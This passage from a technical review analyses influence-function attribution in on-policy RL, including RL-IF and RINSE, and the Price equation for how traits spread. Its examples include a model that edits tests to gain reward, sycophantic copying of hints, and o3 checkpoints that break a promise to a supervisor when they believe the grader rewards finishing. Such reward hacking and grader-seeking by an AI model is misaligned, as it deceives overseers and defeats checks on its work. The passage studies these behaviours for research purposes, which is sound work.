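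To explain why sampling matters more in some tasks, Liu and colleagues multiply the learning rate by $\sqrt\lambda$ and divide by the curvature $\Lambda$. The result is about 18,000 times larger for FrozenLake, a small grid world, than for Ant. But the theorem doesn't justify dividing by the curvature, which enters the bound through $\alpha$ and only makes it larger. Without the division, the difference is about tenfold.

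The theorem also compares the gap with the product of the largest stretches rather than with the effect of a particular rollout. If the later steps shrink that rollout's shift almost to nothing, its optimization effect can be tiny even if its sampling effect is not.

### The record's own score cancels

Both theorems take the update function $F$ as given, so they do not account for anything $F$ leaves out. In $F$, the sampling parameters $\beta$ determine only which records the learner receives. In PPO, they also set the denominator of the importance ratio, the anchor of the KL penalty and the advantages, all of which would change in a rerun. The RL-IF paper does not include the following calculations of this omission's effects.

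Begin with the ratio term, without clipping. Let $d_\beta(s)$ be the frequency with which the sampling policy visits state $s$, and $A_\beta(s,a)$ the advantage of action $a$ there. The average push on the parameters is

$$\sum_s d_\beta(s)\sum_a \pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{\nabla\pi_\vartheta(a\mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}\,A_\beta(s,a) \;=\; \sum_s d_\beta(s)\sum_a \nabla\pi_\vartheta(a\mid s)\,A_\beta(s,a).$$

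The probability of sampling the action cancels against the denominator of the ratio. If the sampling policy chooses an action more often, each occurrence counts for proportionally less. The sampling policy therefore matters only through the states it visits and the advantages.

The same cancellation appears record by record. Let $u_i$ be the score of action $i$ in an episode, and $g_i$ that action's contribution to the update. The score-function identity multiplies $g_i$ by the scores of all actions in the episode. Differentiating the denominator adds $-g_i u_i^\top$, because the derivative of $1/\pi_\beta$ is $-1/\pi_\beta$ times the score. The sum is

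$$\mathbb{E}\Big[g_i\sum_{m}u_m^\top\Big] - \mathbb{E}\big[g_i\,u_i^\top\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[g_i\sum_{m\neq i}u_m^\top\Big].$$

The record's own score drops out exactly at every step of the round. The scores of earlier actions remain and account for the change in which states the policy reaches, while those of later actions account for the change in the returns that follow. At the start of a round, these are the terms $\mathcal{H}_{12}$ and $\mathcal{H}_{12}^\top$ that Rothfuss and colleagues omitted from their low-variance surrogate.

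Liu and colleagues' practical version of $B$ keeps only the record's own score, which should cancel, and omits the scores of the other actions, which should stay. $A$ already contains the effect of the changed action frequencies, because it differentiates the ratio twice with a fixed denominator. RL-IF-full therefore counts that effect twice for this loss. In the two-armed bandit, RL-IF-opt would be exact but RL-IF-full would not. With the REINFORCE loss, which has no denominator, the own-action score belongs in the sum and RL-IF-full would be correct.

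Episodes with several actions are less clear-cut. The earlier test edit takes two actions, opening the file and changing the expected result, each with a probability of 10%. An earlier rollout may have slightly raised the parameter of one or both actions. The table gives the resulting change in the next average update per unit of that shift, for a single step of size 1 and no baseline.

| Parameter raised earlier | Update affected | RL-IF-opt | RL-IF-full | Exact |
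|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening only | Opening | 0.0072 | 0.0153 | 0.0072 |
| Opening only | Changing the result | 0 | 0 | 0.0081 |
| Both equally | Each of the two | 0.0072 | 0.0153 | 0.0153 |

When only the opening action becomes more likely, the full version counts one effect twice and misses the other. When both actions become equally more likely, the duplicated term equals the missing one, so the answer is exact. A rewarded edit makes both actions more likely, so the full version can beat the optimization-only version because its errors offset each other. This may have helped on FrozenLake, where the full version predicted removals better and several moves must succeed before a reward arrives. If more than two actions must succeed, the duplicated term makes up for only one of several missing terms.

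Because of the cancellation, a small $B$ in the gap theorem shows only that dropping the own-action score makes little difference for this loss. It gives no information about the scores of the other actions, which Liu and colleagues did not compute. If $\lambda$ covered a whole episode, the bound would be weaker, because the scores of different actions are uncorrelated and their mean squares add. For 1,000 similar actions, $\sqrt\lambda$ and therefore $\alpha$ would be about 32 times larger.

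### A fixed anchor makes effects fade

The KL penalty pulls the policy back toward the one that sampled the round's rollouts. If an earlier removal shifts the policy, a rerun starts the round from the shifted policy and uses it as the anchor, so the penalty doesn't undo the shift. In the recursion, the anchor stays at the original policy, so the penalty pulls the policy back and undoes the shift.

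Near the anchor, the penalty is approximately quadratic. Suppose that along some direction each step removes a fraction $c$ of the distance to the anchor. With the anchor fixed, a shift of size 1 at the start of the round shrinks to $(1-c)^M$ by its end. If the anchor moves by 1 as well, every step also pulls the parameters toward the new anchor, and these pulls add up to

$$c\sum_{j=0}^{M-1}(1-c)^j = 1-(1-c)^M .$$

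The total is 1, so the full shift remains. At the first step of a round, this holds even without the quadratic approximation, because the gradient of the penalty is zero whenever the policy equals its anchor and stays zero when both move together.

Even a small pull per step matters. If $c$ is 1% and a round has 32 steps, the recursion keeps 73% of the shift after one round and 4% after ten, while the penalty in a rerun would remove none of it. On Ant, the learning rate times the measured curvature is 0.24. If all of that curvature came from the penalty, the recursion would reduce a shift in the sharpest direction to 0.4% within 20 steps. The measured curvature rises with the penalty's coefficient, from 1.3 on FrozenLake with a coefficient of 0 to 65 on HalfCheetah with 1 and 2,400 on Ant with 5. But the tasks also differ in other ways, so the share that comes from the penalty is unknown.

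The sampling matrix $B$ cannot correct this, because Liu and colleagues estimate the penalty from sampled actions with a formula whose gradient is zero for every record at the start of the round. The penalty therefore contributes nothing to $B$ at that point. To include the missing effect, a program would have to differentiate the penalty with respect to its anchor and add the result as a third matrix. RINSE, the data-selection method Liu and colleagues built on these scores, lets the anchor follow the retrained policy when it retrains on saved rollouts, but its scores hold the anchor fixed.

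The fading is real, however, when the anchor never moves. For example, developers who train language models on human feedback often penalize distance from a reference model, as Hu and colleagues describe. If that reference is the original model, it stays the same in a rerun.

### Advantages and the critic

The advantages also depend on earlier training. PPO usually estimates them with a value function, the *critic*, and removing a rollout changes what the critic learns, but the recursion treats every stored advantage as a constant.

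This matters because PPO also uses the critic to estimate distant rewards. It would hardly matter on average if the critic served only as a baseline. PPO adds up the critic's prediction errors over the following steps and gives later errors less weight. On Ant the weight falls by about 10% per step, so it halves about every seven steps. Most information about rewards further away must come from the critic's predictions. The critic learned these in earlier rounds, before the episode began, so the scores of other actions in the same episode cannot capture this route.

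| What depends on the sampling policy | In RL-IF-full | In a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of each action | Counted in both $A$ and $B$ | Changes |
| Denominator of the ratio | Fixed | Changes, and cancels the own-action score |
| States visited | Omitted in practice | Change |
| Returns and the critic's predictions | Fixed | Change |
| Anchor of the KL penalty | Fixed | Moves with the policy |

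A program can differentiate through all of these dependencies if it saves the necessary quantities. Differentiating through the changes in visited states and returns requires the scores of whole episodes, which make the estimate noisier. The derivatives through the anchor and the denominator can be computed exactly, without extra noise.

### Carrying the sampling matrix through segments

The backward pass needs the parameters from every step. SOURCE, the method of Bae and colleagues, avoids this on fixed data by averaging the Hessian over a segment of training and raising the result to a power. The same idea could apply to rounds. If the matrices $C_t$ stay close to their average $\bar C$ over a segment of $K$ rounds, the segment multiplies an incoming shift by about $\bar C^K$.

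The first difficulty is that $\bar C$ is generally not symmetric, because $B$ multiplies gradients at the current parameters by scores at the sampling parameters. Bae and colleagues work with a Hessian, which is symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors and they can compute powers and exponentials by changing only the eigenvalues. Powers and exponentials exist for any square matrix, though, and the formula for the geometric series, which Bae and colleagues state for symmetric matrices, also holds for others if the required inverse exists.

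However, the eigenvalues alone no longer show whether a shift will shrink every round. Suppose that a shift in one parameter shrinks by 10% per round but also adds its full size each round to the shift in a second parameter, which shrinks by 10% as well. Both eigenvalues are 0.9, yet after ten rounds, an initial shift of 1 in the first parameter has produced a shift of 3.9 in the second.

The symmetry returns in one case, when whole-trajectory scores are used with a single REINFORCE step per batch. Tang shows that the combined matrix is then an unbiased estimate of the Hessian of expected return, which is symmetric. PPO loses this property because it takes repeated steps and its advantages are imperfect. A method that takes one small step per round could use the symmetry.

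Even then, the approximation that makes SOURCE practical would remove the effect of interest. Bae and colleagues use EK-FAC, which allows only nonnegative curvature and so rules out growing shifts, but a behavior spreads through on-policy training because shifts grow. In the two-armed bandit, the true multiplier was 2.78, and a method with this restriction cannot return more than 1. Any replacement has to allow growth, and then estimation errors grow too. An error of 0.01 per round in the estimated growth rate puts the result off by a factor of 2.7 after 100 rounds.

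SOURCE also assumes that an example is equally likely to appear at any step of its segment, but a rollout belongs to a single round. This mismatch is easier to fix, because a program can start from the rollout's actual round and apply the power only for the rounds that remain. As of early December 2026, no published method appears to combine segments with changing rollouts. RINSE instead uses windows of at most five rounds, drops the sampling matrix, and does not follow influence from one window into the next.

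## Tests of the sampling effect against retraining

The most direct test of how much the sampling effect matters is to delete data, retrain with fresh rollouts, and check whether the sampling matrix improves the predictions. Liu and colleagues did this on three tasks, comparing RL-IF-full, which includes the matrix, with RL-IF-opt, which leaves it out. They also tested TracIn, the dot-product score that Hu and colleagues had used within a single round.

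### Deleting subsets and single records

Liu and colleagues ran the test on the simulated robots Ant and HalfCheetah, over two rounds of PPO with a KL penalty. For each of 100 random subsets of 4,096 records, they retrained 32 times without that subset, collecting the later rollouts again each time, and averaged the change in a validation loss. With three seeds, this took 9,600 reruns per task.

On FrozenLake, they deleted single records instead, again over two rounds, and estimated the effects from 256 retraining runs. The table gives rank correlations (LDS) for the robots and Pearson correlations for FrozenLake, with standard errors.

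| Estimator | Ant, subsets | HalfCheetah, subsets | FrozenLake, single records |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-IF-full | 0.192 ± 0.033 | 0.218 ± 0.026 | 0.687 ± 0.041 |
| RL-IF-opt | 0.191 ± 0.037 | 0.218 ± 0.027 | 0.461 ± 0.161 |
| TracIn | 0.055 ± 0.102 | 0.138 ± 0.037 | 0.538 ± 0.165 |
| Random scores | −0.031 ± 0.058 | −0.063 ± 0.032 | not reported |

On the robots, the sampling matrix changes the LDS by at most 0.001, so the matrix as Liu and colleagues compute it hardly changes how the subsets rank. They infer that the sampling effect adds little to the optimization effect, but the data don't establish this. The reruns contained the whole sampling effect, and neither version of RL-IF predicted their outcomes well. The Pearson correlations were about 0.18 on Ant and 0.27 on HalfCheetah, so the scores account for about 3% and 7% of the variation in outcomes. The true sampling effect could account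 for much of the rest.

The matrix was also unlikely to help. It uses only the score of each record's own action, which should cancel in PPO. And with two rounds, only a deletion in the first can change later rollouts.

The size of the subsets may have hidden the effect further. According to the listed settings, a round on either robot consists of eight simulations of 512 steps, or 4,096 records, which is also the size of one subset. If the test used these settings, a subset drawn only from the first round would be the entire round, so the subsets must have come from both rounds. About half of the deleted records would then belong to the last round, where RL-IF-opt and RL-IF-full give identical scores. It is also unclear how to delete a second-round record from a rerun that collects a new second round. Each deletion would also remove half of the training data, and MAGIC's first-order predictions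 were already less accurate when Ilyas and Engstrom removed 20%.

Noisy retraining can lower the correlations too. For a true correlation of 0.80 to appear as 0.18 with 32 reruns per subset, the formula of Vary and colleagues requires the variance due to training randomness to be about 600 times the variance due to the choice of subset. On HalfCheetah the ratio is about 255. Vary and colleagues estimated 3.43 for their image classifier. Reinforcement learning is noisier, but Liu and colleagues do not report this ratio. They could estimate it from their existing reruns by splitting each set of 32 into halves and correlating the two halves' averages across subsets. At a ratio of 600, that correlation would be about 0.03.

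The only direct evidence that the sampling matrix helps comes from FrozenLake, and it is weak. The gap between 0.461 and 0.687 is about 1.4 standard errors if their errors are independent. TracIn ignores all later updates but still scored higher than RL-IF-opt, which suggests the ranking of the three estimators is unreliable. Because all three were tested on the same deletions, comparing them within each seed would be more precise, but Liu and colleagues report only averages. Even a clear improvement would not prove the matrix correct, because its errors can offset each other when several actions must succeed together.

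FrozenLake also fits the derivation better than the two robot tasks, Ant and HalfCheetah. Its listed settings are plain SGD and no KL penalty, while both robот tasks used Adam and a KL penalty. The mismatched optimizer and the penalty's fixed anchor could have lowered the scores on the robot tasks, but not on FrozenLake.

### Tests with the later rollouts held fixed

Liu and colleagues also deleted single records and retrained on the rollouts that the original run had recorded. They followed each deletion over a *horizon* of one to five rounds. RL-IF's predictions correlated highly with the measured effects, and the correlation fell only slowly as the horizon grew. TracIn did well at a horizon of one round but failed at longer ones. The workshop paper that preceded RL-IF, *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also reports a strong correlation with fixed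 rollouts. The recursion therefore predicts the optimization effect well over a few rounds.

The horizon can change the sign of a record's effect. In LunarLander, where the policy has to land a spacecraft, some actions that stabilized the lander seemed harmful over a short horizon but improved the policy in the long run. Short horizons also tended to overstate the long-term value of records from late in an episode.

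Correlations were high with recorded rollouts and about 0.2 with fresh ones, but this difference cannot measure the sampling effect because the experiments also differed in other ways. One deleted single records and the other deleted thousands at once, and fresh rollouts add noise that recorded ones do not.

### Measurements on the three tasks

To explain why the matrix seemed to help only on FrozenLake, Liu and colleagues multiplied the typical score size by the learning rate, then divided the product by the largest curvature of the loss. The table gives their measurements and that product.

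| Task | Curvature | Score size | Learning rate | Product | Product divided by curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 1.3 | 2.4 | 0.005 | 0.012 | 0.0092 |
| HalfCheetah | 65 | 12.0 | 0.0001 | 0.0012 | 0.000018 |
| Ant | 2,400 | 12.2 | 0.0001 | 0.0012 | 0.0000005 |

Their theorem does not justify the division by curvature. FrozenLake's scores are smaller than the robots', so its product is ten times larger only because its learning rate is 50 times larger.

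In the last column, HalfCheetah's value is 36 times Ant's, but the matrix made no visible difference on either robot. These measurements cannot show whether this ratio predicts the size of the sampling effect, because they cover only three tasks and the one where the matrix seemed to help used a different kind of test.

### Filtering out harmful records

RINSE, the data-selection method from the same paper, provides indirect evidence about the scores. It trains normally for a window of up to five rounds, ending the window early if the average return falls. It then scores every record in the window with RL-IF-opt and discards those with the most negative scores, usually 10%. It restores the policy from the start of the window and retrains it on the remaining records.

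Liu and colleagues compared RINSE with standard PPO and with *iterative influence-based filtering* (IIF), Hu and colleagues' earlier method, which filters each round using single-round scores. They measured how many rollouts and how much time each method needed to reach 90%, 95% and 100% of PPO's best return. The table gives these amounts as percentages of what PPO needed. The last column gives the extra computation for scoring and retraining as a share of an ordinary round.

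| Task | Rollouts, IIF | Rollouts, RINSE | Time, RINSE | Extra computation per round, RINSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 86% | 75% | 103% | 112% |
| HalfCheetah | 58% | 45% | 64% | 107% |
| LunarLander | 53% | 50% | 90% | 120% |
| BipedalWalker | 75% | 47% | 68% | 62% |
| Hopper | 72% | 64% | 89% | 72% |
| FrozenLake | 64% | 54% | 116% | 128% |

Liu and colleagues report that RINSE saved an average of 42.8% of the rollouts (the six averages in their table give 44%). IIF saved 32% on the same tasks, so single-round scores may already account for most of the benefit. RINSE also reached higher peak returns. The largest gain was on Ant, where the average peak rose from 734 with PPO to 1,643 with RINSE, although with a standard error of 409.

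The time savings are smaller and less certain. RINSE took longer than PPO on Ant and FrozenLake. On all six tasks, the reported training time is shorter than the rollout savings and extra computation would imply. On Ant, for example, RINSE used 75% as many rounds as PPO and 212% of the computation per round, which would take 159% of PPO's time, but the reported figure is 103%. Liu and colleagues do not explain the difference.

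Liu and colleagues varied the maximum window on Ant and HalfCheetah from one to ten rounds, and the benefit leveled off at four or five. A record's influence may still last longer than five rounds. RINSE retrains on recorded rollouts, which fit the retrained policy less well as the window grows, and Liu and colleagues expect this mismatch to limit long windows.

RINSE's success does not show that the sampling effect is small either. Retraining reuses the later rollouts in the window as recorded, so there is no sampling effect to predict within the window. RL-IF-opt, which omits the effect, is therefore the appropriate score for this procedure, even if resampling would change the outcome greatly. The omission could matter only after the window, when the retrained policy collects new data.

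### The toxicity experiment

Liu and colleagues also applied RINSE to the language model GPT-Neo 2.7B, which they trained with LoRA. The model received the first 10 to 15 tokens of toxic texts and generated 30 more. A hate-speech classifier supplied the reward. In case the policy merely exploited this classifier, they measured toxicity with a different one, on continuations of 200 toxic comments from another dataset.

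With a window of two rounds and 10% of the records discarded, RINSE reduced toxicity more than three times as fast as standard training and more than twice as fast as IIF. These speedups are in elapsed time, including the scoring, which made each step take about 1.5 times as long. The Gauss–Newton approximation limited this overhead.

The RINSE model's lower toxicity did not come from producing broken or repetitive text. At equal toxicity, its continuations were slightly more varied than those from standard training. They were also somewhat more predictable to a separate language model, with a median perplexity of 43 against 51.

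The experiment shows that multi-round scores are practical to compute for a model of this size, but it does not test long-range attribution. The scores cover a completion's influence over at most 64 optimizer steps, the length of a two-round window, and the whole run has 9,600.

### An experiment that would separate the two effects

To measure the sampling effect, an experimenter has to make the same deletion in reruns with recorded later rollouts and in reruns with fresh ones. Rege's formula averages over everything that could have happened after the deletion, so the comparison needs many continuations of the original run instead of just one:

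- **Original:** Continue the unaltered learner many times from the end of the chosen round, with different random numbers, and save the rollouts from each continuation.
- **Recorded:** Delete the chosen records from the round's updates and train the altered learner on each saved set of rollouts.
- **Fresh:** Make the same deletion, but let the altered learner collect its own rollouts, as many times as in the other groups.

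The average change from *original* to *recorded* is the optimization effect, and the average change from *recorded* to *fresh* is the sampling effect. RL-IF-opt should predict the optimization effect, and RL-IF-full minus RL-IF-opt should predict the sampling effect. If that difference doesn't predict the sampling effect, the sampling matrix is wrong or incomplete, even if adding it leaves the LDS unchanged.

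PPO also requires choosing which probabilities to use in the denominator of the importance ratio when the altered learner trains on recorded rollouts. They can be the recorded probabilities or those of the altered policy. Using the recorded probabilities moves part of the sampling effect into the *recorded* group, or all of it in the two-armed bandit. Running the *recorded* group both ways would show how much of the sampling effect comes from changed action frequencies and how much from changed states and returns.

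The number of reruns needed depends on the size of the deletion. In the test-editing case, one round of updates raised the probability of an edit from 1% to 1.2%, which raises the average number of edits in the next 64 attempts from 0.64 to 0.77. An experimenter counting edits would need about 340 reruns at each probability to detect this difference at two standard errors. Deletions with a large effect, such as removing all rewarded edits in a round, are therefore more practical to test first.

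Such a test is feasible on a small task. Collecting rollouts and training took Liu and colleagues about 19 seconds per round on Ant, so 9,600 two-round reruns would take about 100 hours if run one after another. The *recorded* group would take at most another 100 hours, since it requires no new rollouts.

Rege proves that an experimenter also does not need fresh rollouts if the policy influences later data only through its actions. The experimenter instead weights the altered learner's result on each saved continuation by the probability that the altered learner would have taken all the later actions, divided by the same probability for the original learner. The weighted average equals the average over fresh rollouts, provided that the altered learner never takes an action the original one could not have taken.

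This is exact, but the weight is a product over every later action. Suppose a round has 4,096 actions and the deletion typically changes each action's probability by 1%. If the changes are independent, the weights have a standard deviation of about 0.7 around their mean of 1. With changes of 5%, the standard deviation is about 170, and a few continuations dominate the average. The shortcut therefore suits only small deletions over short horizons.

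### When training on recorded rollouts breaks down

Over long horizons, runs in the *recorded* group can diverge from the original run. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) repeated a reinforcement-learning run without deleting anything. They started from the same language model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and applied the same updates to the saved rollouts in their original order. This would reproduce the original run if the arithmetic were perfectly repeatable, but the model's accuracy on a set of math problems rose at first and then fell to nearly zero by step 100. When they used importance ratios for each token, capped at 2, accuracy followed the original run until about step 600 and then dropped sharply.

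Sheng and colleagues attribute the collapse to the baseline, which leaves the average update unchanged only while the rollouts come from the policy being trained. Once small numerical differences separate the repeated policy from the one that generated the rollouts, the scores no longer average to zero. The baseline then pushes the two policies further apart, and the gap can grow with every update.

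In a long deletion test, the *recorded* group's results would therefore reflect this instability as well as the effect of deleting the record. As a control, the experimenter can retrain the unaltered learner on its own saved rollouts and shorten the horizon if the learner does not reach the same final state as before.

This collapse also bears on the size of the sampling effect, because the original run, which collected fresh rollouts throughout, did not collapse. When a policy drifts slightly and then samples from its new distribution, the scores average to zero again and the baseline no longer shifts the policy. If Sheng and colleagues' explanation is right, the optimization effect can grow very large in a long run, and the sampling effect must cancel much of it. An estimator that omits the sampling effect would then greatly overstate how much an early rollout changed the final model, even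 if it perfectly predicted reruns on recorded rollouts.

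## Late 2026: how traits spread through a language model's own rollouts

Unrolling methods describe the sampling effect through shifts in the parameters, but a developer may only want to know which behaviors become more common in the later rollouts. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derived an equation for this in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* and recognized it as the *Price equation*, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes a trait's average value from one generation to the next.

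### The Price equation for one update

Let $s(x,a)$ be a score for how strongly completion $a$ to prompt $x$ shows some trait. For the test-editing model, it could be 1 if the completion edits a test and 0 otherwise. The *trait level* $T_t$ is the average score of the completions that the policy samples at step $t$. An update multiplies the probability of each completion by

$$\omega_t(x,a) = \frac{\pi_{t+1}(a\mid x)}{\pi_t(a\mid x)}.$$

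This is an importance ratio between the policies after and before the update. Its average under the old policy is 1, because the new probabilities also sum to 1. If each completion keeps its score, the trait level changes by

$$
\begin{aligned}
T_{t+1}-T_t &= \mathbb{E}_t[\omega_t s]-\mathbb{E}_t[s] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_t[\omega_t s]-\mathbb{E}_t[\omega_t]\,\mathbb{E}_t[s] \\
&= \mathrm{Cov}_t(\omega_t, s).
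\end{aligned}
$$

A trait therefore spreads if the update raises the probability of the completions that show it. When the probability of a test edit rises from 1% to 1.2%, $\omega$ is 1.2 for edits and 0.998 for everything else, and the covariance is 0.002.

The equation also covers traits that don't affect the reward. Suppose the model adds an apologetic comment to half of its test edits and to 10% of its other attempts, and the update changes only how often it edits tests. The share of attempts with a comment then rises from 10.4% to 10.48%, even though the comments earn no reward. Soubki and colleagues call this *trait hitchhiking*.

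If the trait is internal to the model, such as the strength of a pattern in its activations, the same completion can get a different score after the update. The equation then has a second term, $\mathbb{E}_t[\omega_t\,\Delta s_t]$, called *transmission*, where $\Delta s_t$ is the change in score. This term is zero for a trait that a program computes from the text alone.

### How the covariance relates to attribution scores

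Soubki and colleagues do not connect their equation to attribution, but a short calculation does. For a small parameter change $\Delta\theta$, the ratio $\omega$ is about $1+\Delta\theta\cdot\nabla\log\pi(a\mid x)$, so

$$\mathrm{Cov}_t(\omega_t,s) \approx \Delta\theta\cdot\mathbb{E}_t\big[s\,\nabla\log\pi\big] = \Delta\theta\cdot\nabla T_t .$$

The last step is the score-function identity with the trait score as the averaged quantity. If the update is a plain gradient step, $\Delta\theta$ is a sum of contributions $g_i$ from the $N$ rollouts in the batch, and the covariance splits into one term per rollout:

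$$T_{t+1}-T_t \approx \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\cdot\nabla T_t .$$

Each term is the TracIn score that Hu and colleagues used within a round, with the trait level as the attribution target, so the two accounts agree over one small step.

The covariance alone does not identify the responsible rollouts, because Soubki and colleagues compute it on separate evaluation completions. The update made a completion with a high trait score and a high $\omega$ more likely, but that completion need not resemble the rollouts that caused the update.

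### Experiments with GRPO

Soubki and colleagues trained their models with GRPO, a relative of PPO that has no critic. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of completions, subtracts the group's average reward from each completion's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. They took one optimizer step per batch and left out clipping, so each update was close to a REINFORCE step.

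The first experiment used a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each, small enough to calculate everything exactly. Each action had a hidden quality that determined its chance of a reward, and a trait that was correlated with quality but had no effect on the reward. Over 2,000 updates, traits became more common if their correlation with quality was positive and rarer if it was negative.

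In the second experiment, a language model with half a billion parameters answered arithmetic questions with four options. Each prompt included a hint from a user, such as a guess that the answer is B. Only correct answers earned a reward. Soubki and colleagues measured sycophancy as how much more often the model chose a wrong answer when the hint suggested it than when the hint suggested a different wrong answer. This difference is 0 if the hint has no effect and 1 if the model always copies it.

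When training hints were correct 10% or 25% of the time, this difference was near zero after 100 updates. When they were correct 50% of the time, one of three training runs ended up following almost every wrong hint, and at 75% or 90%, two of three did. Copying hints beats guessing among the four options only when the hints are correct more than 25% of the time, which fits these results. A model trained without hints learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly, so copying stops being useful once a model can do the arithmetic. Runs with the same hints may have ended so differently because some learned to copy first and others learned the arithmetic first.

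Copying a good hint directly produces correct answers, so it increases the reward even though the reward formula has no term for hints. Copying is therefore hardly a hitchhiking trait in the way the apologetic comment is. The table experiment demonstrates hitchhiking more clearly.

The third experiment tracked internal traits while a two-billion-parameter model learned to solve word problems. The traits were features found by a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. To rule out transmission, Soubki and colleagues measured the features at one layer and trained only the layers after it. Features that correlated positively with reward at the start generally became stronger, and those that correlated negatively became weaker. Both trends leveled off after three to five updates, although accuracy kept improving.

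### How closely the estimates agree

In the hint experiment, Soubki and colleagues estimated the covariance at every update, added up the estimates, and compared the sum with the change in sycophancy measured on new completions. Averaged over the three runs, the final values differed by less than 0.016 in every condition. For the internal features, the estimated and measured changes per update had a correlation of 0.98 and a regression slope of 1.02.

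This agreement is little evidence of how training works, because with fixed scores the equation holds for any change in the policy, whatever caused it. The estimate reweights completions from the old policy by their probability under the new one, so the experiments test whether a few samples are enough to estimate an exact identity. In the table experiment, the final error was at most 0.005 with 64 or more samples per update and reached 0.024 with fewer.

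The estimate also requires the updated policy, so it cannot predict the next update. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a method of accounting and say that forecasting would need a further rule for how the policy and the trait scores evolve. A fixed correlation with reward would not be enough, because the correlation depends on what the policy currently samples. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, studies hidden traits that a model picks up from a judge's scores. In one experiment, training lowered the average of the numbers the model produced from 9.5 to between 3 and 6, and this drift was one reason that the conditions for transfer changed during training.

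### Why varied training may favor general strategies

A forecast needs some account of why $\omega$ is large for one trait and small for another. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which Teun van der Weij and colleagues wrote with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces *trait selection decomposition*, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Most arguments about which traits training favors are qualitative, and van der Weij and colleagues want such measurements to provide a shared basis for comparing and testing them. They tested the framework on several training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, for the same total compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is *reward-seeking*, in which a model works out what its grader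 rewards and does that.

A rough calculation shows why. While a behavior is rare, its log-odds rise at a rate proportional to its probability, because the policy has to sample it before the grader can reward it. The number of updates it needs to become common is therefore inversely proportional to its starting probability. If the developer divides a fixed number of updates among $n$ environments, a trick that works in one environment can be rewarded in only $1/n$ of them, while a general strategy can be rewarded in all of them. The general strategy can then start out $n$ times rarer and still become common at the same time. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the boundary between the trick winning and the general strategy winning is a straight line. *Physics of RL* reports an approximately straight boundary in a toy model of the same question. In that model, however rare reward-seeking is at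 the start, enough variety in training makes it dominant by the end.

### When a behavior is too rare to learn

If a completion either shows a trait or doesn't, the Price equation reduces to the trait's current frequency times its average relative gain. So a trait that never occurs cannot spread, and a rare one spreads slowly even if each occurrence earns a large reward.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this by setting the starting probability of one behavior, writing a certain movie quote word for word. They fine-tuned some copies of a model to produce the quote more often and trained others against it until its probability was close to zero. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only completions containing the whole quote.

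Models with the raised probability learned the behavior quickly, and those with the suppressed probability never learned it. Among the unmodified models, Qwen2-7B started at about 3.5% and learned the behavior after a 40-step plateau, while Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and failed to learn it. The two models also differ in size and generation, so comparing them does not establish a threshold. Clay and colleagues saw a similar pattern on a competition math problem.

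They attribute the failure at 0.5% to the low chance of producing the exact quote. But 1,000 completions would contain five successes on average, so the quote may well have appeared. Their training objective includes a KL penalty that pulls the policy back toward the starting model, which could have undone the gain from one success before the next.

Partial credit removes the barrier. Clay and colleagues also rewarded completions that came close to the quote and, in the math task, those that completed intermediate steps. They report that a model can learn behaviors it almost never showed at the start if the reward is sufficiently detailed and correct. Such a reward leads the policy toward the target in stages by reinforcing completions the policy already samples.

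Rarity matters for attribution in two ways. In the two-armed bandit, holding later rollouts fixed understated an early reward's effect by a factor equal to the final probability divided by the starting one. For a climb to 50%, that factor would be about 14 starting from 3.5% and 100 starting from 0.5%. A rare success is also harder to replace. After losing one, a model needs about 29 attempts on average to produce another at a 3.5% success rate, and 200 at 0.5%. Even when successes are rare, if the behavior would have spread anyway, deleting an early success mainly delays it, and a measurement at the end of a long run might show almost no effect.

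### Reward-seeking during the training of o3

A movie quote is easy to detect, but developers worry more about broad dispositions. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured one such disposition, reward-seeking, at several points in a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run trained capabilities and included no safety training.

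Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model that acts to satisfy its grader and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. Højmark and colleagues therefore fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on synthetic documents to change their beliefs about the grader. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, while the other's implied the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table gives the share of attempts in which they broke it.

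| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Coding style showed a similar trend. Across 14 evaluations, the checkpoints increasingly followed the style the grader supposedly preferred over the one users or developers preferred, though the strength of the trend varied. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, behavior changed comparatively little over the run.

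Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen a model's disposition to shift toward the grader's preference. Højmark and colleagues also measured versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests for reward. These versions shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

The o3 result may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

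### What tracing a disposition would take

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have unrolled a reinforcement-learning run to find which episodes produced a broad disposition. The closest is a GPT-Neo experiment in which Liu and colleagues scored completions for their effect on toxicity over windows of two rounds.

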